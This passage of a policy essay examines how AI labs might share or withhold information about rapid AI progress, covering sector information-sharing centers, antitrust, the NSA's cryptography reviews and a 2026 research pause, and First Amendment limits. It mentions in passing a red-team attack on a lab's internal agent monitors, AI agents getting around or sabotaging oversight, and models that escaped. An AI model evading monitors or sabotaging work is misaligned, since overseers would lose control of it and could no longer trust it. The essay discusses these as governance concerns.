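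OpenAI also argues that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could make companies compete harder. This is a useful reply to the worry that progress metrics encourage racing, though metrics shared only with CAISI would not reassure rivals. OpenAI's proposal would require incident reports for "deployed models", which might leave out unreleased models like those that escaped a month later. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws on the same risks, so the details of the federal duty would matter a lot.

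AI companies disagree about reporting requirements. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the audits and data-sharing duties in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

### Access by contract

A company can also share secrets with an outside evaluator under a contract, as Anthropic did for METR's redacted assessment. The contract specifies who else may see them, and the company remains free to publish them.

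These arrangements can reveal more than a written summary. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them, which a regulator can't do from one company's summary.

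A private evaluator's files are outside FOIA, so they need no exemption, but a court or Congress could still subpoena them. The main weakness of private evaluation is that the company chooses the evaluator and can refuse requests. The evaluator may also hesitate to criticize a company whose permission it needs for the next study.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger position. The company would still hire them, but it would have to give them the unredacted records they reasonably needed. The verifiers would have to describe any serious limit on their access. The company could redact the published report only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets or national security. If the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

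## Sharing warnings through sector information centers

When an evaluator warns one lab about a weak safeguard, other labs with the same weakness may not find out. Banks, power companies and hospitals deal with this problem through *information sharing and analysis centers* (ISACs), which collect threat reports from firms in one sector and send out alerts. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and now has thousands of members.

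### How one bank warns the others

Suppose a bank in Ohio finds that criminals are emailing its staff a file that steals passwords. A warning would pass through five stages:

1. **Membership.** The bank must belong to FS-ISAC, which admits financial firms, charges larger ones more, and makes all of them accept its confidentiality rules.
2. **Submission.** The bank sends in the criminals' email address, a digital fingerprint of the file and a description of the attack. It does this voluntarily.
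3. **Removal of identity.** The bank can have its name left out, so that customers and competitors don't find out who was attacked.
4. **Analysis.** The center's staff compare the report with others and judge how serious and widespread the attack is.
5. **Alert.** Members receive a warning with enough detail to block the address and search their own computers for the file.

The bank loses very little by sharing, because the criminals threaten every member and a rival bank can't win customers by knowing about a malicious email.

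The sender of each alert chooses a label from the *Traffic Light Protocol* to show how far recipients may share the alert. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the alert | How an AI lab might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A briefing for the safety chiefs of other labs |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Details of a flaw in a common way of monitoring AI |
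| Amber | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | A flaw that business customers must guard against |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public | Advice for AI security researchers |
| Clear | Anyone | A public warning |

A member that ignores one of the protocol's labels breaks the center's rules and may lose its membership, but ignoring a label is not a crime. The labels don't expire, although a sender can loosen one later. They also don't override a subpoena.

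### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies once worried that exchanging warnings with competitors would break antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said publicly that antitrust should not stop legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and Congress went further the next year with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Firms that follow its rules receive four main protections:

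- **Liability.** People cannot sue a firm for sharing threat information in the way the Act allows.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange the information and help each other respond.
- **FOIA.** The government must withhold what firms share with it under the Act.
- **Regulation.** Agencies generally may not use the information to regulate the sender's lawful activities.

Sharing with the government also does not waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* notes.

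The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it late that year, but only until January 30, 2026. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, President Trump signed another extension on February 3, which applied retroactively and ran to September 30. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

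The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

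During the first lapse, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not commit to it, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Cybersecurity Dive reported that firms that had stopped might not resume sharing for an extension of only two months. An AI company would have even more reason to want lasting protection before revealing something much more sensitive than a malicious email address.

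### Does the law cover a warning about research speed?

The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action taken on or through a computer system that could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security of a system or its data. Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator* describes the information that firms may share, which includes signs of hostile scanning, security flaws and methods of defeating security controls.

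A doubling of research speed is none of these, because the lab has authorized the research and nobody is attacking its computers. If a foreign hacker tried to steal the training method behind the doubling, the Act would protect a warning about the hacker's techniques. It might also protect a warning that an AI agent had found a way around the lab's monitors, since that could be a method of defeating a security control. Neither warning would need to mention the pace of research.

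Congress created an older program, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (PCII), in 2002. A company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and ask for protection. If the department accepts the information, it must withhold it from FOIA requesters. Regulators and people suing the company also face limits on using it, and officials who leak it can go to prison. The company can still publish what is in its own files.

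Under the U.S. Code, the program covers past and planned assessments, projections and estimates of the vulnerability of infrastructure, as well as operational problems to the extent that they relate to the infrastructure's disruption. A lab's forecast that its next model could disable power grids might qualify as a projection of the grids' vulnerability. The growth rate behind the forecast would be harder to include, because it describes the lab's research rather than a weakness in any grid. Even if PCII covered the rate, the program carries information to the government, so it would not help the lab warn other labs.

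### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI to share intelligence on threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish it.

By February 2026 the project was still an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nick Andersen, a senior federal cybersecurity official who told reporters he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The center does not appear to have opened since. The technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, had argued for using existing centers instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. This makes sense for warnings about ordinary hacking, which software companies and banks also face, but less sense for warnings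 about a jump in research speed, which a center full of software companies would have little idea how to handle.

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House announced in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. It had already begun to receive intelligence on vulnerabilities and decide which ones to patch first, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that its core legal protections come from the 2015 Act, so they depend on the Act's short extensions and probably cover only what it defines as a threat.

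The Department of Homeland Security has also revived a council in which officials and infrastructure companies discuss threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the old one's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

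### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

For the leading AI companies, the closest thing to a working ISAC is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

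- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy.

The third category is broader than the 2015 Act, because a model can have a worrying ability without anyone attacking it. Model autonomy could plausibly include the ability to do AI research alone. A growth rate could be evidence of a capability, but is not one.

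According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use shared information for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. These include improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, but not using a competitor's warning to make a model more capable.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, a February 2026 report on the agreement's first year, said members had successfully shared information in the covered categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether any member has reported a jump in autonomy. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies and to build channels to governments. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, is not a member, and neither is any startup.

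Members have been cautious even about distillation, the copying technique that Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that antitrust law had made members conservative even about discussing detection, and Just Security reports that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. If companies hesitate to discuss a threat from Chinese competitors that costs all of them money, they will probably hesitate more to discuss their own research speed.

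### A lab's pace doubles

A Forum member's models might gain about four points a quarter on an internal index for a year, then gain eight the next quarter.

The lab first has to decide whether the apparent doubling in the pace of progress is real. One quarter's scores are noisy, and METR's estimate for Anthropic changed considerably when METR revised its assumptions. Waiting another quarter would make the lab more certain, but if the doubling is real, those two quarters will bring as much progress as the whole previous year. A cautious lab would send an early warning and mark it as uncertain.

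The lab would probably submit the notice as a capability of concern, since no other category comes close to fitting. A useful notice might include the approximate increase and its range, whether extra computing power explained it, and any safeguards that had stopped keeping up. It would leave out the training method. The lab's lawyers would want to read the notice first, which could take weeks.

Removing the lab's name from a warning would do little to hide its source. When FS-ISAC sends out an anonymous alert, any of thousands of banks could have supplied it. The Forum has six members, so each recipient would have only five candidates, and recent model releases might narrow those to one or two.

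The notice would go to safety and security staff at the other five companies, probably marked Amber+Strict. SpaceXAI would not receive it, and the government would not either under the current agreement. The lab could still brief CAISI separately, and California might see the figure in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

The recipients could then:

1. look for the same acceleration in their own data;
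2. test whether their monitoring could keep up with twice as much AI-written code;
3. tighten security, in case the news attracted spies;
4. ask the sender which safeguards had failed first.

These precautions are sensible but weaker than what a bank can do with an alert, because a bank can block a malicious address within minutes and no lab can block another lab's progress. Only a joint slowdown by the labs would directly gain time, and it is also the response that carries the most antitrust risk.

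### Rivals learn that a gain is possible

Five competitors would also learn from the notice that someone had found a much faster way to work. The agreement forbids them to use the notice to compete, but a safety chief who has read it cannot forget it when her company next plans its budget. She could argue for more spending on automated research without mentioning the notice, and nobody could prove where the idea came from.

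A lab could reduce this risk by reporting the safety problem without revealing how fast its research is moving. If its monitors missed sabotage once AI agents began producing more code than reviewers could check, other labs could fix the same weakness without knowing that the lab's research had doubled in speed. The lab could report the speedup to CAISI, which is better placed to judge its urgency. This division would suit an ISAC, because a broken monitor resembles the flaws that existing centers handle. However, no rule requires a lab to report either the safety problem or the speedup.

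### Why members may stay silent

An ISAC depends on firms choosing to share, and many do not. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated exchange, which Congress had backed in the 2015 Act, fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One large federal contributor had stopped taking part, so the fall is not evidence that companies in general lost interest. A sharing system can depend heavily on a few participants, and the Forum has only six.

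The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A lab whose pace has doubled has reason to fear all three. It is also likely to be ahead of other labs, so it would give the most valuable warning and get the least in return. A lab that was behind could receive every alert without having anything to submit.

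The Forum also recommends that taking part in a sharing group not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would otherwise share less. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for early signs that fall short of a serious incident. A jump in research speed is one such sign. But if a lab keeps quiet about it, neither its competitors nor the government will know that a warning was due.

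### Antitrust risk and the Schiff–Banks bill

A lab can tell rivals about a speed-up without agreeing with them to slow down, but a court might have to decide whether the warning led to such an agreement. If six labs receive the alert and four then delay their next models, a plaintiff could cite the alert and the delays as evidence of a secret agreement, even if each lab decided alone.

Labs have good reason to take antitrust risk seriously. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit claims a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports.

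U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. The bill would give companies an antitrust defense if they shared information in good faith and only to deal with listed AI security risks. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. A company using the defense would have to prove that this was its purpose, and recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

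The bill lists AI that improves itself, or substantially helps to improve itself, but only if it does so autonomously and creates a substantial risk of another listed harm. Those harms include theft by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of infrastructure and loss of human control. A lab whose researchers used AI to double their pace would therefore have to connect that speedup to one of those harms.

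| What the lab tells its rivals | 2015 Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker tried to steal its training code | Covered | Probably covered |
| An AI agent found a way around its monitors | Possibly covered | Covered if it substantially weakens oversight |
| Its next model could disable power grids | Probably not covered | Covered if the harm could be significant |
| Its research pace has doubled | Not covered | Covered only if AI is improving autonomously and the change creates a listed risk |

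The defense for sharing would not cover exchanges of "price or cost information", so it might exclude computing costs as a share of research spending, one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues favor. The bill would still allow a court to stop sharing that breaks antitrust law and is likely to increase AI risks overall. The Attorney General could use that provision if alerts were encouraging labs to race.

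Just Security argues that legislation is urgent because internal lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts directly and official reviews take months. Its authors helped develop the proposal and support the bill, so they are not neutral, but Meserole's testimony supports their account of the effect of antitrust fears.

Others suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These criticisms apply more strongly to a joint slowdown, which could protect the leading labs from competition, than to an alert about a broken monitor. Congress could protect such alerts first and debate slowdowns separately.

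### No seat for the public

Even a legal alert would reach only the Forum's members, not outside safety researchers, the labs' customers or people whose jobs might be at risk. The members also fund the body that would decide whether to tell these outsiders. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that the government may want to keep some AI capabilities ambiguous for a while. But it sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information, because civil society can't respond to what it doesn't know, and too much government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

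A center could give a seat to an independent researcher, who would be bound by the same confidentiality terms as members but would have the right to say publicly if labs ignored a serious warning. It could also publish how many alerts it sent in each category. A yearly count of jailbreaks would be harmless, but if the count for model autonomy rose from zero to one, competitors and journalists would try to work out which lab the alert came from.

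## Voluntary review and requests to hold back research

The Frontier Model Forum relies on companies choosing to share what they know. An agency can also ask companies to withhold information. Without a legal order, it might invite researchers to show it their papers before publication or ask them to pause a line of work. Such requests could cover information that most other controls miss, including a private lab's own files and a growth rate on its own.

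The NSA has made both kinds of request about cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In the early 1980s it asked academics to let it read their papers before publication, and in 2026 it asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

### Why the NSA had to ask

Few people outside government studied cryptography before the 1970s. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) describes how businesses then began to connect their computers and university mathematicians took up the subject. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that published research would help foreign governments find flaws in their own codes, switch to codes the agency couldn't break, or attack American codes. The United States also kept some code machines in use for decades, so a single paper could make a lot of equipment obsolete early.

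The first attempts to restrain this research went badly. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that in 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support them. The government took no action, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

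The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler designed by three engineers in Seattle. After public protests, it lifted both orders in 1978.

Research grants gave the NSA a little more influence. The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to show it cryptography proposals, but said it would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its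 cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

None of this gave the NSA control over research that the government hadn't paid for. An old statute bans publishing information about diplomatic codes, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), but no law covered cryptographic research in general. Inman publicly complained that the government had too little power over such research. By 1980, Foley reports, the Justice Department had concluded that the existing export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

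### The 1981 scheme

The NSA had no power to compel anyone, so it turned to negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because they had no security clearances, and had not asked for any, and so couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary.

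The group instead recommended a voluntary trial, which worked like this:

1. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser the other three.
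4. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

Davida, also a member of the group, was the only one to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* describes a committee with a similar worry. The committee saw an important difference between informing the NSA about a paper and letting the NSA restrain it. The agency would have to take legal action to stop publication.

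Davida had some reason for concern. In April 1982, The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* said that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practice it voluntarily.

In practice the reviewers asked for very little. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, thought that two of them had implications for national security, and settled both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Foley gives a lower figure of 25 papers by March 1982, perhaps because the count stops earlier.

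These figures show that review could be light, but not that it kept anything dangerous out of print, since an author who expected trouble could skip it. The NSA mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through and make existing codes unsafe. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, because other people would already have copies.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did, and few papers caused problems.

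The scheme seems to have faded as cryptography outgrew those conditions. Xerox had sent the NSA a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, for review, and in 1989 the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but another reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet. Merkle published the work the following year.

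### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Wallerstein wrote his history for a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The panel studied whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. Its 1982 report, usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but very little of it from universities or scientific publications. The panel thought the United States would gain more security by staying ahead than by keeping secrets, and it wanted no limits on most university research.

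It did accept an intermediate control for a small gray area between open and classified work. A technology had to meet four conditions to fall into it:

1. It was developing quickly, and basic science soon led to applications.
2. It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production methods.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
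4. The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

A university doing such work for the government could agree to send manuscripts to the funding agency when it submitted them to a journal. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes. It could not require them, but it could still classify the research.

If China replaced the Soviet Union in this test, a new training recipe might well meet the first three conditions. It would often fail the fourth, because Chinese labs do their own advanced research. A growth rate would probably fail the third, since a foreign military couldn't learn how to do anything from it.

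President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, left out the gray area between unrestricted and classified research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, agencies are to classify it. They may not otherwise restrict how researchers carry out or report this work unless a statute provides for it.

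The directive's own argument is mainly that American research is strong because people exchange ideas freely, and that a country that restricts the exchange may lose the lead it wanted to protect. Another argument is that a researcher can find out whether her work is classified, but has to guess whether it falls into a vaguer category. Stanford had this problem when the Department of Energy proposed its first rule on unclassified nuclear information. Classification also requires a harm test and clearances, which are enough trouble to limit how much officials keep secret. If officials had an easier option, they would probably use it more often, which is roughly how federal agencies ended up with more than 100 labels for unclassified information.

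This leaves agencies to choose between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted. Suppose a university team with a federal grant finds a cheap way to double the speed of AI research. An official who wants three months to prepare must either classify the result, which could lock out the foreign students who helped to find it, or let the team publish at once. A cautious official might classify too much. Another might informally ask the university to delay publication, perhaps in a quiet phone call. NSDD-189 doesn't forbid such requests, so the policy may shift some control from written rules to private requests, which are harder for anyone else to see. The Corson panel's 60-day review would have been slower than a phone call, but it would have been more public and had a fixed end.

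The clarity argument still seems strong for university research, where most results are harmless and many people need to know the rules. It is weaker for a few large companies whose lawyers already review everything they publish.

No president appears to have withdrawn NSDD-189. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, and the Pentagon did so in 2010. But it is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without Congress. Its exception for statutes also allows restrictions under export law.

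The directive gives AI companies little protection in any case. Its rule about classification applies only to federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. A lab that funds its own research and keeps the results secret meets neither condition. A university team that used a federal grant to measure AI progress from public data would be covered. The exclusion in the export rules is broader, because it can cover a company's privately funded research if the company intends to publish it.

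### The 2026 pause

The AI companies began talks with the NSA and CAISI about code-breaking mathematics in the summer of 2026. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

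The secret came out in a single week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for the move to those same standards to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA and two other federal offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that these messages confused even security experts, and that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. *The New York Times* reported the NSA's request on Thursday.

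In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the new quantum-resistant standards, and the companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

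The statement does not mention a request to pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This seems like a polite objection.

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates could help an outsider work out how quickly the models were improving at this kind of mathematics, so the companies may also have been protecting a measure of progress.

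Much of the rest depends on unnamed sources, and some of it has not happened yet:

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by Anthropic and OpenAI | They found weaknesses, told the government, restricted access to the findings, and are limiting their models' ability to help develop new attacks |
| Reported by unnamed sources | The NSA asked for a pause; Anthropic has held off since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November |
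| Proposed by the NSA, according to unnamed sources | Security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do |

VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied with the pause, but Reuters' sources, in the story carried by Geo News, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. The NSA has shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not find out how widely the agency planned to apply them. Governments often require clearances for private employees on secret projects, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If the clearance rule became binding, Davida's prediction about voluntary schemes would look much more accurate than it did in the 1980s.

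### How the 2026 request differs from the 1981 scheme

In 1981, researchers could keep working while the NSA read their papers, but the 2026 request stopped the work, and no end date is public. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in this field is similar, the pause may already have taken up more than half of the lead. But an agency that waited for a manuscript could be too late, because a model that finds a weakness might also be able to turn it into a working attack soon afterward.

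The 1981 scheme was also public, so anyone could read its terms and Davida's objections to them, and Inman later praised it at a congressional hearing. The 2026 arrangement stayed secret for months. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though he thinks the approach to encryption was smart. Secrecy had a purpose, because rivals who heard about a pause would have known there was something to find. But it also meant that outsiders could not ask whether the pause was too broad. Some researchers at the companies were frustrated that they had to pause their work when the need to find and replace weak codes was greatest.

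An author who disagreed with the NSA in 1981 could appeal, and could publish anyway if the appeal failed. No appeals panel is known to exist for the AI companies. The NSA apparently gave no order, so a company that agreed to pause would also struggle to show a court what it was challenging. The researchers have even less recourse, because their employer made the decision that in 1981 was left to the author.

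A better request would borrow from the older scheme. The NSA could make the request in writing, explain its reasons to a few people at the company, and set a date when it would expire unless the company agreed to renew it. A small panel that the NSA didn't control could hear objections. Officials could tell Congress in confidence at the start and publish the terms once the danger had passed.

The companies' dependence on the government makes these protections more important. Xerox gave way in 1989 over a single paper. Leading AI companies need much more from officials, who can award contracts, approve exports and decide how to treat new models. In June, Anthropic had to switch off two models after one letter from the Commerce Department. On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and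 Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). On the day of the joint statement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the accord.

None of this proves that officials forced anyone to pause. The companies took their findings to the government themselves, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when. He may well mean it, but a company that disagreed would have good reasons not to say so in public.

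A request to withhold a growth rate would put a company under the same pressure with less justification. The NSA could point to the specific danger that someone might break codes that banks and governments still use, and it has the expertise to judge that danger. No agency has comparable expertise on the pace of AI research, and an official who asked a lab to keep its pace secret might be trying to protect the country from a rival or to spare the administration an awkward debate. If the lab agreed, the public might never learn about the request.

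## First Amendment limits on controlling private information

An AI lab could refuse an official's request to keep its pace of research secret. The government would then need a law or a court order to silence the lab, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits both.

Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a law targets something other than the message, courts usually apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit.

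The government's power to stop someone from disclosing a secret also depends heavily on how that person learned it. The government can often bar people from revealing what it told them in confidence, but it has much less power over facts they found out for themselves, such as a lab's measurement of its own research.

### Information received from the government

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised in writing not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without showing it to the agency first. The government sued, and accepted for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced the agreement anyway and made Snepp hand over his profits, including about $60,000 in advances. The Court reasoned that a former agent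 who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the CIA, which knows more, would have recognized as harmful.

Snepp's case is probably the strongest precedent for controlling unclassified information, but the Court's reasoning was thin. Just Security notes that the Court heard no oral argument, received no full briefing on the merits, and dealt with the First Amendment in one footnote. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect classified information and the book had revealed none. Even under the majority's ruling, the CIA would have to ask a court to stop publication if it could not agree with an author about cuts to a submitted manuscript.

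Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar idea to people who had never worked for the government. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a spiritual group called the Aquarian Foundation and its leader were suing a newspaper. The trial court ordered the group to give the newspaper information about its donors and members, but barred the newspaper from publishing it. The Supreme Court upheld the ban under a test much like intermediate scrutiny, because the newspaper had obtained the information only through the court's procedures. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere.

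The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), which the Supreme Court declined to review, is a closer analogy to information about AI progress because it concerned numbers. In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish how many national security demands for user data it had received in six months, including any types of which it had received none. The FBI said the exact counts were classified. Congress later allowed companies to report such counts only in broad bands.

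In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals court applied strict scrutiny and still ruled for the government. It accepted that exact counts could show adversaries which platforms the government was watching and how its surveillance changed over time. The court also accepted that if Twitter published its counts, other companies would want to do the same, and an adversary could combine them. The judges relied mainly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyer could not read, although he had passed a background check. The case took more than eight years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to national security claims.

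Officials defending secrecy for a lab's growth rate would cite the Twitter case because it shows that a court may accept a ban on publishing even totals. But Twitter's totals counted the government's own demands, and publishing them threatened its surveillance. A lab's growth rate measures the lab's work, in which the government may have played no part.

### Information the speaker already had

In the 1980s a grand jury called a Florida reporter to testify about alleged wrongdoing he had been investigating at a local prosecutor's office and a sheriff's department. State law forbade him ever to disclose his testimony. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Florida could not enforce that ban after the grand jury had finished its work. Before he testified, the reporter had been free to publish what he knew, and the state could not take that freedom away by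 requiring him to testify.

The Court repeated a rule from earlier cases. If someone lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish its publication only to further "a state interest of the highest order". Protecting people's reputations is not normally enough.

By the same reasoning, a lab that reported its growth rate to a regulator would keep the right to publish the figure. In a separate opinion, however, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state might have good reasons to stop a witness from revealing what he had told the grand jury, even if it could not stop him from revealing the underlying facts. A regulator might therefore be able to stop a lab from announcing that it had filed an urgent report, but not from publishing the growth rate that prompted it.

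The *Butterworth* ruling has limits that matter for AI. It concerned a permanent ban, and the Court did not decide whether a state could silence a witness during an investigation. It also concerned alleged official misconduct, one of the most protected subjects of speech. The speed of AI research is clearly a matter of public concern, but a court might give more weight to the government's interest if publication could help a foreign power.

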